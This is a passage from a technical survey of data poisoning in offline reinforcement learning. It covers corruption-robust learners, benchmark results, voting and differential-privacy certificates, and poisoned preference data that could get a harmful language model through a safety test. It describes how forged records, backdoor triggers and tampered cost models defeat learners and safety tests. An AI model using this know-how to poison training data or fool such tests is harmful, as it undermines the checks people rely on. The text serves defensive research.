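| A | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 450 | 9 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 5 | 50 | 9 |

The proposed policy would cause violations in 10% of cases, twice the 5% limit. If the allowance counts the next case as a violation with the largest weight, the method permits action B about 17% of the time on clean data. An attacker who erases six of the nine violations under B, or 1.2% of the records, lowers the estimate for the full proposed policy to 4.95%, and the method then approves that policy without a further cap.

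β also caps the weight of any forged record, much as Panacea does. But unlike Panacea's cap for importance sampling, β depends on the recorded outcomes, so an attacker who makes the calibration data look safer can raise it. A user who keeps recording outcomes after deployment could still discover the problem. Two hundred new cases would contain about 20 violations instead of the permitted 10, provided the attacker cannot edit those records as well.

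## Learning algorithms that tolerate a bounded amount of corruption

The methods in the last section assume an accurate log. Other researchers assume that an attacker has falsified part of it, and work out how good a policy a learner can still find. Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier work on this question for offline learning. In their model, the attacker sees the log of N transitions and can rewrite a fraction η of them. Researchers still use this model, for instance in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026).

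### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

The theory mostly concerns linear Markov decision processes with d features, the kind that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues studied. In these processes, the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, so the learner estimates only d numbers per step, however many states there are. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature and d is the number of pairs.

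For episodes of τ steps with expected rewards between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker can force a loss of the order of dτη relative to the best policy. No algorithm can keep its loss below this level with a probability above 1/4 in every environment. Since the return is at most about τ, the loss is of the order of dη as a share of the possible range.

The proof depends on the attacker being able to put all the false records in one state-action pair. The grid on which Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB has 25 states and 4 actions, so d = 100. A log of 10,000 transitions then has at most 100 records of the rarest pair. An attacker who can alter 0.2% of the log can change 20 of those rewards from 0 to 1, which raises the pair's average from 0.5 to 0.7. If another action in the same state has a true average of 0.6, the learner can't tell which action is better. Whichever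 it picks, the log is consistent with an environment in which that action earns 0.1 less than the other each time.

Estimating a single average is much easier, because changing 20 rewards out of 10,000 moves the overall average by only 0.002. But the learner has to estimate 100 averages from one log, and the attacker can make all 20 changes to the rewards behind the average with the least data. Collecting equal amounts of data on every pair doesn't remove the problem, because the bound holds however the log is collected. It also holds if the attacker changes only rewards and knows how often each pair occurs but has not seen the log.

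Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible once the number of features d reaches about 1/η, where η is the contamination rate. At η = 3.2%, which was enough to cancel the safety test's Hoeffding margin, the limit is only about 31 features.

### Robust value iteration

The algorithm, robust least-squares value iteration, works backwards from the end of the episode. It first splits the log at random into τ parts, one for each step. For the last step, it fits a weighted sum of the features to the recorded rewards. For each earlier step, it adds the estimated value of the next state to each recorded reward and fits the total. Every fit uses robust regression, which limits the error even if a fraction η of the data points are arbitrary. The policy then takes the action with the highest estimated value. Splitting the log keeps each fit's data independent of the value estimates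 it uses, but leaves each fit with only 1/τ of the data.

The guarantee depends on how well the log covers the features. Let ρ measure the coverage in the direction with the least data. In a table, ρ is the rarest pair's share of the log, so it is at most 1/d. If ρ is above zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ constant × [ √( (σ + τ)² τ³ poly(d) / (ρ² N) ) + (σ + τ) τ² η / ρ ]

where σ measures the noise in the rewards, poly(d) is an unspecified polynomial, and the constant depends on δ. The first term shrinks as the log grows, but the second stays the same, so even unlimited data can't make up for a fixed share of false records. With evenly spread data, the second term is of the order of dτ³η, which matches the unavoidable loss except for the powers of τ. The algorithm doesn't need to know η or ρ, as long as the regression method doesn't. But the bound is useful only if η is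 below ρ, because otherwise the attacker could falsify all the data in the weakest direction.

Because most logs leave some actions out, Zhang and colleagues compare the learned policy only with policies that the log covers. In the tabular case, their measure of coverage, κ, is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy visits a state-action pair and how often the log contains it. The learner subtracts a penalty from the value of poorly recorded actions. For a pair that makes up a share ν of the log, the part of the penalty that allows for corruption is about τ√(η/ν). If ν equals η, the attacker could have written every record of that pair, and this part is about as large as the whole range of returns.

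On a very large log, the loss relative to the comparison policy is then of the order of

[ (σ + τ) τ + τ²√d ] × √(dκη)

This grows with √η instead of η, which makes a big difference at low rates. When η = 0.0001, √η is 0.01, which is 100 times η. The user also has to supply η to calculate the penalty, just as they have to supply k for Panacea.

*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) reduces the dependence on d. It assumes that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and that the learner doesn't know which. Its bound replaces √d with √s, so if 10 features out of 10,000 matter, the bound is about 32 times smaller. The version with the best statistical accuracy takes too long to compute in general, and the faster version tolerates corruption less well.

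### Why the learner cannot adapt to an unknown rate

Suppose a log records 9,900 patients who received a standard dose, which worked for half of them, and 100 who received an alternative, which worked for all of them. If an attacker can alter 1% of the log, two explanations fit the data equally well. The log may be accurate, or the alternative may never work and the attacker may have rewritten all 100 outcomes.

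A learner that, given enough data, finds the best policy on every clean log must choose the alternative. If the attacker rewrote the outcomes, the success rate falls from 50% to zero. Zhang and colleagues generalize this example by proving that, for any η up to 1/2, a learner that does well on every clean log must, in some environment, lose at least half of the largest possible reward with probability at least 1/4. This is true even if the learner knows that the corruption rate is either η or zero, but not which.

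The problem comes from the data's poor coverage of the alternative dose. If half the patients had received each dose, changing 1% of the records could have moved either success rate by at most 2 percentage points.

A method that only has to perform at least as well as πb can meet that requirement by keeping the standard dose, but it then misses the improvement if the alternative does work for everyone.

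A learner that can gather new data can create the missing coverage by trying both doses equally often. Zhang and colleagues cite an online algorithm that gets within about √(κη) of the best policy without being given the corruption rate η, provided it has an exploration policy with good coverage. Without such a policy, the best online method they knew of tolerates a corruption rate of only about 1/√T, where T is the length of the learning period, though it doesn't need to be given the rate either.

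For a hospital, gathering new data means giving patients a dose that may not work, a risk that batch learning is supposed to avoid. The new data may also be false. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) tests learners under attacks that continue after the learners move from logged data to live learning.

### Weighting records by uncertainty

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to learners without a fixed list of d features, such as neural networks. It measures corruption by its total size, C, instead of by the number of false records, so changing 1,000 rewards by 0.01 counts the same as changing 10 rewards by 1. The attacker in this paper alters the reward and the next state during collection, after the collector has chosen an action, and therefore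 can't invent records of an action nobody took.

The algorithm gives less weight to records with high uncertainty, which are those that few others resemble. A record's uncertainty is high if two value functions can agree closely on the rest of the log and still disagree about that record. In a linear model, the inverse square of the uncertainty is roughly the number of records that carry information about the same combination of features. Reducing a record's weight makes it more isolated and raises its uncertainty further, so the algorithm recalculates the weights until none changes by more than a factor of two.

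If the log covers everything well, corruption in a linear model causes a loss of order dC/n, where n is the number of episodes. Ye and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Without full coverage, their bound still grows in proportion to C, but it is hard to interpret because it includes a coverage measure that depends on the weights themselves.

The method needs C as an input. If C is unknown, Ye and colleagues suggest a setting that keeps the loss at the same order as on clean data, provided C is at most about √n. Luo and Gao found the same scale for estimating an average.

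Ye and colleagues tune the setting in their experiments, but someone with only a poisoned log has no clean environment in which to compare settings. Their practical version, UWMSG, trains ten networks and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. Over twelve tests with corrupted rewards or transitions, it averaged a return of 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same learner without weights.

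### Robust IQL

IQL held up better than most learners in the tests by Yang and colleagues. It learns its policy by imitating recorded actions and gives more weight to those that seem to have done better than expected. Yang and colleagues attribute its robustness mainly to this imitation step. They prove that corruption can make the learned policy worse than the one IQL would have learned from clean data by at most an imitation error plus

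[ 2 R_max / (1 − γ)² ] × √( M C / N )

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, M is a coverage measure that is at least 1, N is the number of transitions, and C now also includes a term for altered states and actions.

This formula has explicit constants, so a user can calculate the bound for a specific case. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and the best possible coverage, the corruption term stays below 10% of the largest possible return only if at most one reward in 8 million is wrong by 1. In the same setting, if 30% of the rewards are wrong by 1, the formula allows a loss of about 155 times the largest possible return. In the experiments, IQL lost less than half its score on average at that rate, so the bound is far too loose to predict the actual loss. The proof also assumes that the learner has already found the correct value function, although corrupted data can distort the learned value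 function too.

IQL's weak point is false next states, which produce a few extremely wrong targets for the value function. Squared-error fitting gives these targets a large influence. Robust IQL (RIQL) instead uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. It also puts all the measurements on the same scale, trains several value functions, and uses a low estimate from among them. Corrupted records tend to make these functions disagree, which lowers the estimate and reduces the records' influence on the policy. When Yang and colleagues corrupted the next states at random in the hopper task, IQL scored 1.3 and RIQL scored 51.5.

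### Benchmarks with several kinds of corruption

Two later methods build on this work. TRACER, the algorithm in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024), estimates a distribution over each action's value and gives less weight to records for which that distribution is wide. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, avoid value functions by starting from the Decision Transformer (DT), which predicts the next action from the preceding states and actions and the return the user wants. Their robust version, RDT, gives less weight to actions and rewards it predicts badly, and replaces the worst outliers with its own predictions.

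The table shows average scores at a 30% corruption rate. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. The first three rows use three simulated robots. The last two use a wider set of tasks with small logs, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the first three.

| Corruption | Plain imitation | CQL | RIQL | Later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One element, random | 23.7 | 35.5 | 60.0 | TRACER 61.1 |
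| One element, adversarial | 20.5 | 26.6 | 56.2 | TRACER 58.1 |
| All four elements, random and adversarial | 16.0 | 4.7 | 20.3 | TRACER 24.5 |
| One element, random, small logs | 31.1 | 3.8 | 29.3 | RDT 57.8 |
| One element, adversarial, small logs | 25.5 | 3.0 | 30.1 | RDT 54.3 |

When only one element of the data, such as the rewards, was corrupted, RIQL lost 17% of its clean score under random corruption and 22% under adversarial corruption. When all four elements were corrupted, it did little better than plain imitation. Plain imitation of the clean data for the same robots scores about 24, which is a rough estimate of how well the policies that produced the log perform. By that estimate, RIQL did worse than those policies and TRACER did about as well. UWMSG averaged only 3.5 on the small logs with random corruption, even though it comes from the theory with the matching lower bound.

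RDT's corrections could also remove useful evidence. A genuine but unusual action is hard to predict, so RDT may treat it as an error and replace it with a more common one.

### Repairing the log

In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to restore corrupted records before learning begins. They use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. The first model estimates how much noise each record contains, and the method flags the records with the highest estimates. A second model, trained on the rest, then reconstructs the flagged records from the steps around them. Deleting corrupted records didn't fully restore performance, especially with small logs, because it broke up the sequences of events.

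They tested five learners on twelve tasks with 30% corruption:

| Learner | Random noise in states | After repair | Adversarial changes to states, actions and rewards | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 | 15.4 | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 | 37.4 | 33.6 | 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 | 40.2 | 27.5 | 39.4 |
| DT | 45.0 | 58.3 | 47.8 | 54.1 |
| RDT | 51.9 | 57.8 | 41.7 | 49.3 |

Repair helped every learner on average. Without repair, both robust variants did worse under adversarial corruption than the learners they were meant to improve. RIQL scored 27.5 against IQL's 33.6, and RDT scored 41.7 against DT's 47.8. A learner's resistance to one kind of corruption is therefore poor evidence of its resistance to another.

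The adversarial changes in these tests were designed to lower a value estimate, not to fool the repair method. A forged trajectory identical to a real one except for a better outcome might not look noisy.

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, likewise report that even robust algorithms fail when states, or several elements of the data at once, are corrupted. They improve IQL and RIQL by training them towards solutions where small changes in the network's parameters affect the loss less.

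Work from 2026 extends the tests to harder robot tasks, but mostly with random faults. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaces 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. Its learner did best at every level on a cube task. In a maze, the older method ReBRAC did better than it at 20% and 30% but worse at 40%. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) gives more weight to actions with distinctive consequences. When several faults occurred together, standard training lost 12.9 percentage points on one benchmark and 17.8 on another, while the reweighted version lost 6.8 and 9.8.

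### Can a user read a safety margin from these bounds?

A policy can be close to the best one and still be worse than the current policy, πb. If the best policy has value 0.80 and πb has value 0.75, a learner guaranteed to come within 0.10 of the best may return a policy with value 0.70. A robust learner can return a policy worse than πb every time without violating its guarantee, whereas a Seldonian algorithm may do so with probability at most δ.

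Zhang and colleagues' theorem for incomplete coverage comes closest to a safety guarantee, because the comparison policy can be πb. If πb produced the log, κ is 1, and the theorem bounds how much worse than πb the learned policy can be, with probability at least 1 − δ. But the theorem omits the constants in this bound, so a user can't calculate it.

Setting the missing constants and logarithms to 1 gives an idea of the scale. For the grid with d = 100, with ten-step episodes, noiseless rewards and an unlimited log, keeping the loss relative to πb below 10% of the range requires fewer than one false transition in about 120 million. Under the theorem for full coverage, the limit is one in 100,000 for the same loss relative to the best policy. By the lower bound, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below 10% once about one transition in 500 is false. The true limit could be anywhere in between,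 a range too wide to base a clinical decision on.

Even with exact constants, the user would need to know η, and a guarantee of "at most 0.1 worse than πb" would still permit harm. Certificates computed for one trained policy avoid the hidden constants but have other limits.

Robust learners are more useful in candidate selection, where they can propose a better policy from a partly false log. A test on verified data can then determine whether to use that policy. The test should exclude repaired trajectories because a model's predictions have replaced part of the recorded data, so these trajectories are no longer independent samples from πb.

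## Certificates for policies trained on possibly poisoned data

A certificate is the number of records an attacker can change, in any way, without affecting a given property of a trained policy. Unlike the asymptotic robustness bounds, it is a number the user can calculate for a particular policy. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first such certificates for offline reinforcement learning, covering the action a policy takes in a given state and the total reward of an episode.

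### Policies that vote

COPA divides the log into groups of trajectories with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns each trajectory into a number. For video games, Wu and colleagues add up all the pixel values in a trajectory's frames and take the remainder after dividing by the number of groups. A trajectory's group depends only on its own content, so adding or deleting one trajectory doesn't change which group the others are in. COPA then trains a separate policy on each group. In every state, each policy votes for an action, and the combined policy takes the action with the most votes. Ties go to the action that comes first in a fixed order.

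When an attacker adds or deletes a trajectory, only one group changes, so at most one vote changes. Suppose 50 policies split 30 to 20 between a low and a high dose. Each vote that switches from low to high narrows the gap by two. After four switches the count is 26 to 24, and after five it is 25 to 25. If the low dose wins ties, the certificate covers five changes. If the high dose wins ties, it covers only four. In general,

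changes tolerated = ½ × (votes for the winner − votes for the strongest rival − t), rounded down

where t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise.

Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old one leaves its group and the new one may land in a different group. A certificate for four or five changes therefore covers only two replacements. The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows the hash function and chooses which groups the forged trajectories land in, and even if a single forged trajectory gives the attacker full control of a policy's vote.

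The user can calculate the certificate without a clean log. If the available log gives a tolerance of five changes, every log within five changes of it leads to the same action. This includes the clean log if the attacker made at most five changes. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, also stress that voting methods do not assume clean training data.

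The number of policies limits how many changes the certificate can cover. Even if all 50 policies agree, it covers at most 25 changes, however long the log is. Covering the 49 forgeries that defeated the importance-sampling test would take at least 98 policies, so with a log of 1,500 days, each policy would have to learn from about 15 days of data.

### Voting over several time steps

The policies' votes may be almost evenly split in some states, such as when the ball is about to reach the paddle in a video game. COPA can protect these states by adding up the votes from the last few steps.

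Wu and colleagues illustrate voting over several steps with six policies and two actions. In the current state, the vote is 3 to 3 and action 1 wins the tie, so an attacker who takes over one policy can reverse the decision. Over the last seven steps, action 1 leads 36 to 6. Taking over a policy that voted for action 1 every time switches seven votes. Action 1 still leads 22 to 20 after two such takeovers, but loses 15 to 27 after three. Voting over seven steps therefore tolerates two corrupted policies, while voting on the current state alone tolerates none.

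Another version of COPA chooses the number of steps that gives the largest average lead. In the same example it tolerates only one change, because the attacker can also influence this choice. If the attacker makes two policies always vote for action 2, the average lead over eight steps shrinks to half a vote, while action 2 leads by four votes in the current state. COPA then counts only the current votes and picks action 2.

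Wu and colleagues tested COPA on two video games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a driving simulation called Highway. The table shows their results for 50 policies trained with DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action. The tolerances are averages over the states in an episode.

| | Reward, ordinary training | Reward, voting | Reward, voting over 4 steps | Changes tolerated, voting | Changes tolerated, voting over 4 steps |
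|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

In Freeway, the player crosses a road and should usually move forward, so recent votes are a good guide to the next action. In Breakout and Highway, which require quick changes of direction, voting over four steps sharply reduces the reward but hardly affects the tolerance, so a policy can have a good certificate and still perform poorly.

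The certificates cover changes to only a small fraction of the training trajectories. The average is 16.8 of 121,892 trajectories (0.014%) for Freeway and 2.1 of 209,049 (0.001%) for Breakout. With only 30 policies, these averages fall to 9.9 and 1.1. Running many policies is also slow. With 50 policies and the version of the method that chooses its own number of steps, a Freeway episode took 79 seconds instead of 2.5.

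### Bounding the total reward

One changed action can take the agent to states it would not otherwise visit. Certificates for the states on its usual path therefore do not bound the total reward if an attacker can change any action on that path.

COPA searches all the paths an attacker could cause. For a given number of changes to the training data, it finds which actions could win the vote in the first state, tries each in a simulator, and repeats this in every state that follows. The lowest total reward on any path is the certified lower bound.

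Changing the winning action is often much easier than forcing a particular one. Suppose 20 policies give three actions 10, 9 and 1 votes, and earlier actions win ties. An attacker can make action 2 win by changing one vote, but needs to change seven to make action 3 win. Six changes could bring action 3 to 7 votes, but actions 1 and 2 would then have to drop to 6 or fewer each, which takes seven changes, four from action 1 and three from action 2.

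When the votes come from several time steps, finding exactly which actions an attacker can force is NP-complete and therefore too slow in general. Wu and colleagues instead use a quick calculation to find a set that includes every action the attacker can force and perhaps some the attacker can't. The resulting bound is valid but may be lower than necessary.

The search also assumes a deterministic environment, where every episode starts in the same state and an action in a given state always has the same result. Even then, the number of paths can grow exponentially, so Wu and colleagues shortened the episodes to 400 steps for Freeway and 75 for Breakout. Without poisoning, the policies earned rewards of only 4 and 2 in that time. The search could cover Highway's 30-step episodes in full.

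For random environments, Wu and colleagues suggest trying each action several times to find its likely results, which would give a bound that holds with high probability. Insulin dosing would need this approach because a patient's response can vary. The dose would also have to come from a fixed list, since policies choosing from a continuous range would rarely vote for exactly the same dose.

### Newer voting certificates

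COPA makes the worst-case assumption that changing one trajectory can switch any policy's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many training labels an attacker must change to switch each classifier's vote. It studies image classifiers under an attacker who can change only the labels of the training images.

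In the 30-to-20 example, an attacker has to switch six votes if the leading action wins ties. If every vote takes at least three changes to switch, the attacker needs 18 changes, and the certificate covers 17 instead of five. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of images, 10 classifiers with this calculation tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median than 1,000 classifiers with the usual assumption that one change can switch a vote. Using fewer groups would help greatly in a clinic, where each policy needs enough patients to learn from. But the exact calculation applies to extremely wide neural networks and changed labels. Offline reinforcement learning would need a similar calculation to be developed, because a changed reward can affect the estimated values of many states.

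Ghitu and Wicker certify language models, and distinguish guaranteeing that an output stays unchanged from guaranteeing that a particular harmful output is ruled out. In the 20-policy example, one change can alter the action, but forcing action 3 takes seven changes. If only action 3 is dangerous, the relevant certificate covers up to six changes.

One experiment applied this kind of certificate to a model that chooses software tools for a user's request. The 50,000 training examples were split into 500 groups, and a copy of the model was trained on each. The median certificate was 249 examples, meaning that an attacker would have to change at least that many, or 0.5% of the data, to make the combined model call a different valid tool. The combined model chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. A response took 150 seconds on one graphics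 processor instead of 0.3, although running the copies in parallel would remove the delay. Training only the last three layers of each copy made responses about six times faster, but lowered the accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

### Training with calibrated noise

The multi-level certified defence of Liu and colleagues uses random noise instead of votes to limit an attacker's influence. It covers trajectory-level and transition-level corruption, and its reward bound also holds for continuous actions and stochastic environments.

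The method relies on differential privacy, which researchers developed to stop published results from revealing whether a particular person's record was in the data. Let M be a training algorithm that uses random noise. M is (ε_DP, δ_DP)-differentially private if, for any two logs D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and any set S of policies,

Pr( M(D₁) is in S ) ≤ e^(ε_DP) × Pr( M(D₂) is in S ) + δ_DP

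If both parameters are small, changing one record hardly changes how likely the algorithm is to learn any particular kind of policy. This protects the record's privacy and also limits the effect of a forged record. The algorithm caps each record's influence on every training step, then adds random noise in proportion to the cap. For trajectory-level corruption, it caps the influence of each whole trajectory instead.

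The same inequality holds for r changed records, but with larger values of ε_DP and δ_DP. In the simplest analysis, ε_DP grows in proportion to r. From here on, both parameters refer to all r changes together.

Let π be the policy learned from the clean log and π̃ the one learned from the poisoned log. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and b, then

J(π̃) ≥ e^(−ε_DP) × ( J(π) − b·δ_DP )

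J is an average over the training noise as well as the environment. The proof of the bound applies the definition of differential privacy to the set of policies whose value is above some number t. Integrating the resulting inequality over t from 0 to b turns the probabilities into expected values and gives J(π) ≤ e^(ε_DP) J(π̃) + b·δ_DP, which rearranges to the bound.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the clean policy has a value of 0.80, and each changed trajectory adds 0.01 to ε_DP. For 30 changed trajectories, ε_DP is 0.3, and if δ_DP is 0.001, the poisoned policy has a value of at least 0.741 × 0.799 = 0.59. For 70 changes, the bound is about 0.40, half the clean value.

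An ε_DP of 0.01 per trajectory takes a lot of noise. Liu and colleagues get much better results with Rényi differential privacy, which keeps closer track of how privacy loss builds up over many training steps. For returns between 0 and 1, its version of the bound is

J(π̃) ≥ e^(−ε_R) × J(π)^(λ/(λ−1))

where λ is a number above 1 that sets how the method measures the difference between two distributions, and ε_R is the limit on that difference. On Freeway, with DQN and a medium noise level, policies certified in this way kept the same action under 58.7 changed trajectories on average. The simpler analysis of the same kind of training gave only 0.7.

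### How much poisoning the noise can withstand

On Freeway, Liu and colleagues certify that the reward falls by no more than 50% when up to 7.17% of the trajectories are poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. On Breakout, the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%.

Much of this difference comes from the size of the logs. Liu and colleagues used 976 Freeway trajectories, so 7.17% is about 70. COPA's 0.008% would be less than a tenth of a trajectory in that log, so it must refer to the 121,892 trajectories of the original experiments, where it is about 10. On Breakout, the counts are about 75 for Liu and colleagues and 16 for COPA. The newer method's percentages are about 900 times COPA's on Freeway and 270 times on Breakout, but it tolerates only about seven and five times as many poisoned trajectories. The counts aren't directly comparable either, because COPA counts an altered trajectory as two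 changes while Liu and colleagues count it as one, and COPA's reward bound applies to a single shortened episode.

For certificates of individual actions, Liu and colleagues' method has a smaller advantage over COPA on Breakout than on Freeway. At noise levels where DQN earned about as much with their method as with COPA, their method tolerated an average of 58.7 changed trajectories on Freeway, compared with 10.1 for COPA. On Breakout, the averages were 7.6 and 6.6. With less noise, their method averaged 3.2 on Breakout, which was worse than COPA.

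Noise also makes the policies worse when nobody has poisoned the log. The table shows average rewards in clean environments, including Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. C51 is a learner that estimates the whole distribution of future rewards.

| Problem and learner | No noise | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| Freeway, C51 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 15.1 |
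| Breakout, DQN | 385.4 | 366.6 | 320.8 | 268.4 |
| Breakout, C51 | 389.3 | 369.0 | 270.4 | 102.7 |
| Half Cheetah, IQL | 96.5 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 83.4 |

The loss of reward from training with high noise ranges from 14% for Half Cheetah to 74% for C51 on Breakout. Any fall that the certificate allows under poisoning is in addition to this loss, because J(π) in the bound is the value of a policy trained with noise. For example, if DQN's high-noise reward on Freeway fell by half, it would be 8.0, or 40% of its reward without noise.

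The attacks tested did less damage than the certificates allow for. When Liu and colleagues reversed the rewards in 10% of the Half Cheetah trajectories, the policies trained with medium noise earned 68.5 on average, above the certified lower bound of 48.8. With 20% reversed, they earned 61.0, and the bound was 23.2. These attacks changed only the rewards and did not target the defence, so a better attack could come closer to the bound.

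*Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that no private method for reinforcement learning yet matches those for training ordinary neural networks. It proposes a practical algorithm with privacy guarantees that cover whole trajectories.

*PrivORL* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the log itself private by training a generator on it with calibrated noise and releasing only the artificial data the generator produces. The method is designed for privacy, but any policy learned from the artificial data inherits the same limit on the influence of each real record, so the bound of Liu and colleagues should apply to it. The limit does not cover the public datasets used to train the generator first, so an attacker who poisoned those could have a much larger effect.

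### What a certificate leaves open

A certified action is the same action that the clean log would have produced, but it may still be a bad one. If the log covers too few patients with kidney disease, all 50 policies may choose the same dangerous dose for those patients, and the certificate would then have the highest possible tolerance. The certificate also doesn't cover an error that affects every record, which can distort all the policies at once.

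Both reward bounds require interaction with the environment, which a purely offline user doesn't have. COPA's search has to try actions in a simulator, and Liu and colleagues estimate J(π) by training 50 policies with different random noise and running each one ten times in the game. The certificates for individual actions need only the policies' votes, so an offline user can calculate them for any recorded state.

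Estimating J(π) adds uncertainty. With 500 runs and a failure probability of 0.001, the statistical inequality that Liu and colleagues use subtracts about 8.7% of the largest possible reward from the measured average. This calculation assumes that all 500 runs are independent, but the ten runs of each policy share the same training noise. If only the 50 policies count as independent, the subtraction rises to about 28%.

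A user with an accurate simulator may not need the reward bound, because they can run the learned policy in the simulator and measure its value directly, whether or not someone poisoned the log. They can still use the bound to calculate how much an attack might have lowered that value. If the learned policy has a value of 0.50 and ε_DP is 0.3, the clean log would have produced a policy with a value of at most about 0.68.

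### Joining a certificate to a safety test

A safety test could provide the estimate of J(π) that an offline user lacks. Suppose a hospital group trains policies with noise on a verified copy of its log, and a test on separate verified data shows that their average value is at least 0.80. Individual hospitals then run the same training on their own copies of the log, which someone may have altered. If the current policy πb has a value of 0.55 and each altered trajectory adds 0.01 to ε_DP, the hospitals' policies are on average no worse than πb with up to 37 altered trajectories, ignoring δ_DP.

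This works only for different copies of the same log. If the hospitals add new patients, every new trajectory counts as a change, even if it is genuine. A hospital with access to the verified test data would do better to test its own policy directly.

A certificate for the learning stage doesn't protect against a poisoned safety test. Even if the learned policy is exactly the one that the clean log would have produced, it may be worse than πb, and forged test trajectories can get it approved.

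The two methods complement each other better against backdoors, which a safety test can miss. A voting certificate works in any state the policy encounters, including one with a trigger. If the vote there is 45 to 5, an attacker who changed up to 19 trajectories can't have caused the action, however ties are broken. The system could therefore go back to πb whenever the vote is too close. This protects only against small attacks, however. The *BAFFLE* backdoor altered 10% of the records, so every group would probably contain some altered records.

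Voting policies also make importance sampling harder, because taking one fixed action in each state leads to large weights. Mixing the voting policy with πb, as Thomas and colleagues do with their candidates, reduces the weights. The certificate still covers the voting part of the mixture.

Voting could protect the test itself. Suppose a user divides 1,500 test trajectories into 11 groups, tests the policy separately on each, and approves it only if all 11 tests pass. If an attacker adds ten forgeries, at least one group stays clean. A bad policy can pass only if a clean group wrongly approves it, so the user has to divide δ by 11. With 136 trajectories in each group and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding margin is about 4.5 times as wide as for the undivided log. In the two-meal example, the margin rises from 0.28 to 1.27, so no policy can pass. Deleting the ten largest weighted returns from the undivided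 log gives the same protection and lowers the average by at most 0.06.

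## Poisoned preference data and safety tests for language models

Researchers have also built Seldonian safety tests for language models. In these tests, the log contains people's opinions of answers instead of measured outcomes, and a model trained on those opinions produces the scores.

### Learning from stored comparisons

Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, the language model is the policy, and each episode has a single step. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

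Pr( people prefer y₁ to y₂ ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) )

If the rewards are equal, people choose each answer half the time. If they differ by 2.2, people choose the better answer 90% of the time.

In offline reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the stored comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly under it while staying close to a reference model, π_ref. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It replaces r(x, y) in the formula with β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) and fits the language model π to the comparisons. The constant β sets how strongly π is kept close to π_ref.

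### A held-out test for harmful answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, presents HC-RLHF, which builds on Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF trains a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a separate cost model on comparisons of harmfulness. It tries to keep the average cost below a limit during training but does not guarantee success.

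HC-RLHF divides the prompts between candidate selection and a safety test. Candidate selection looks for the most helpful model that satisfies

average cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ limit

K is deliberately large to offset the multiple comparisons problem. With batches of 128 answers, 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.5, while the test adds a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations.

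In the safety test, the candidate answers the held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. A t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost, and the algorithm returns the candidate only if this bound is within the limit. The test needs no importance weights, because the candidate can write new answers without anyone acting on them.

Chittepu and colleagues used HC-RLHF to train three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They then used GPT-4o mini to compare the LLaMA model's answers to 100 prompts with those of a model trained with Safe RLHF. GPT-4o mini judged the HC-RLHF model more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%, and more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

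They also ran the smallest model through 30 trials at δ = 0.1, and the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. With no failures in 30 trials, the failure rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%. But every candidate passed the test, so these trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. The trials also relied on the learned cost model to define "unsafe".

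### What each stage depends on

| Stage | Data it depends on | What false data could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Helpfulness comparisons | Make bad answers look helpful |
| Cost model | Harmfulness comparisons | Make harmful answers look safe |
| Candidate selection | Its share of the prompts, and both models | Favour a harmful candidate |
| Safety test | Held-out prompts, and the cost model | Approve a harmful candidate |

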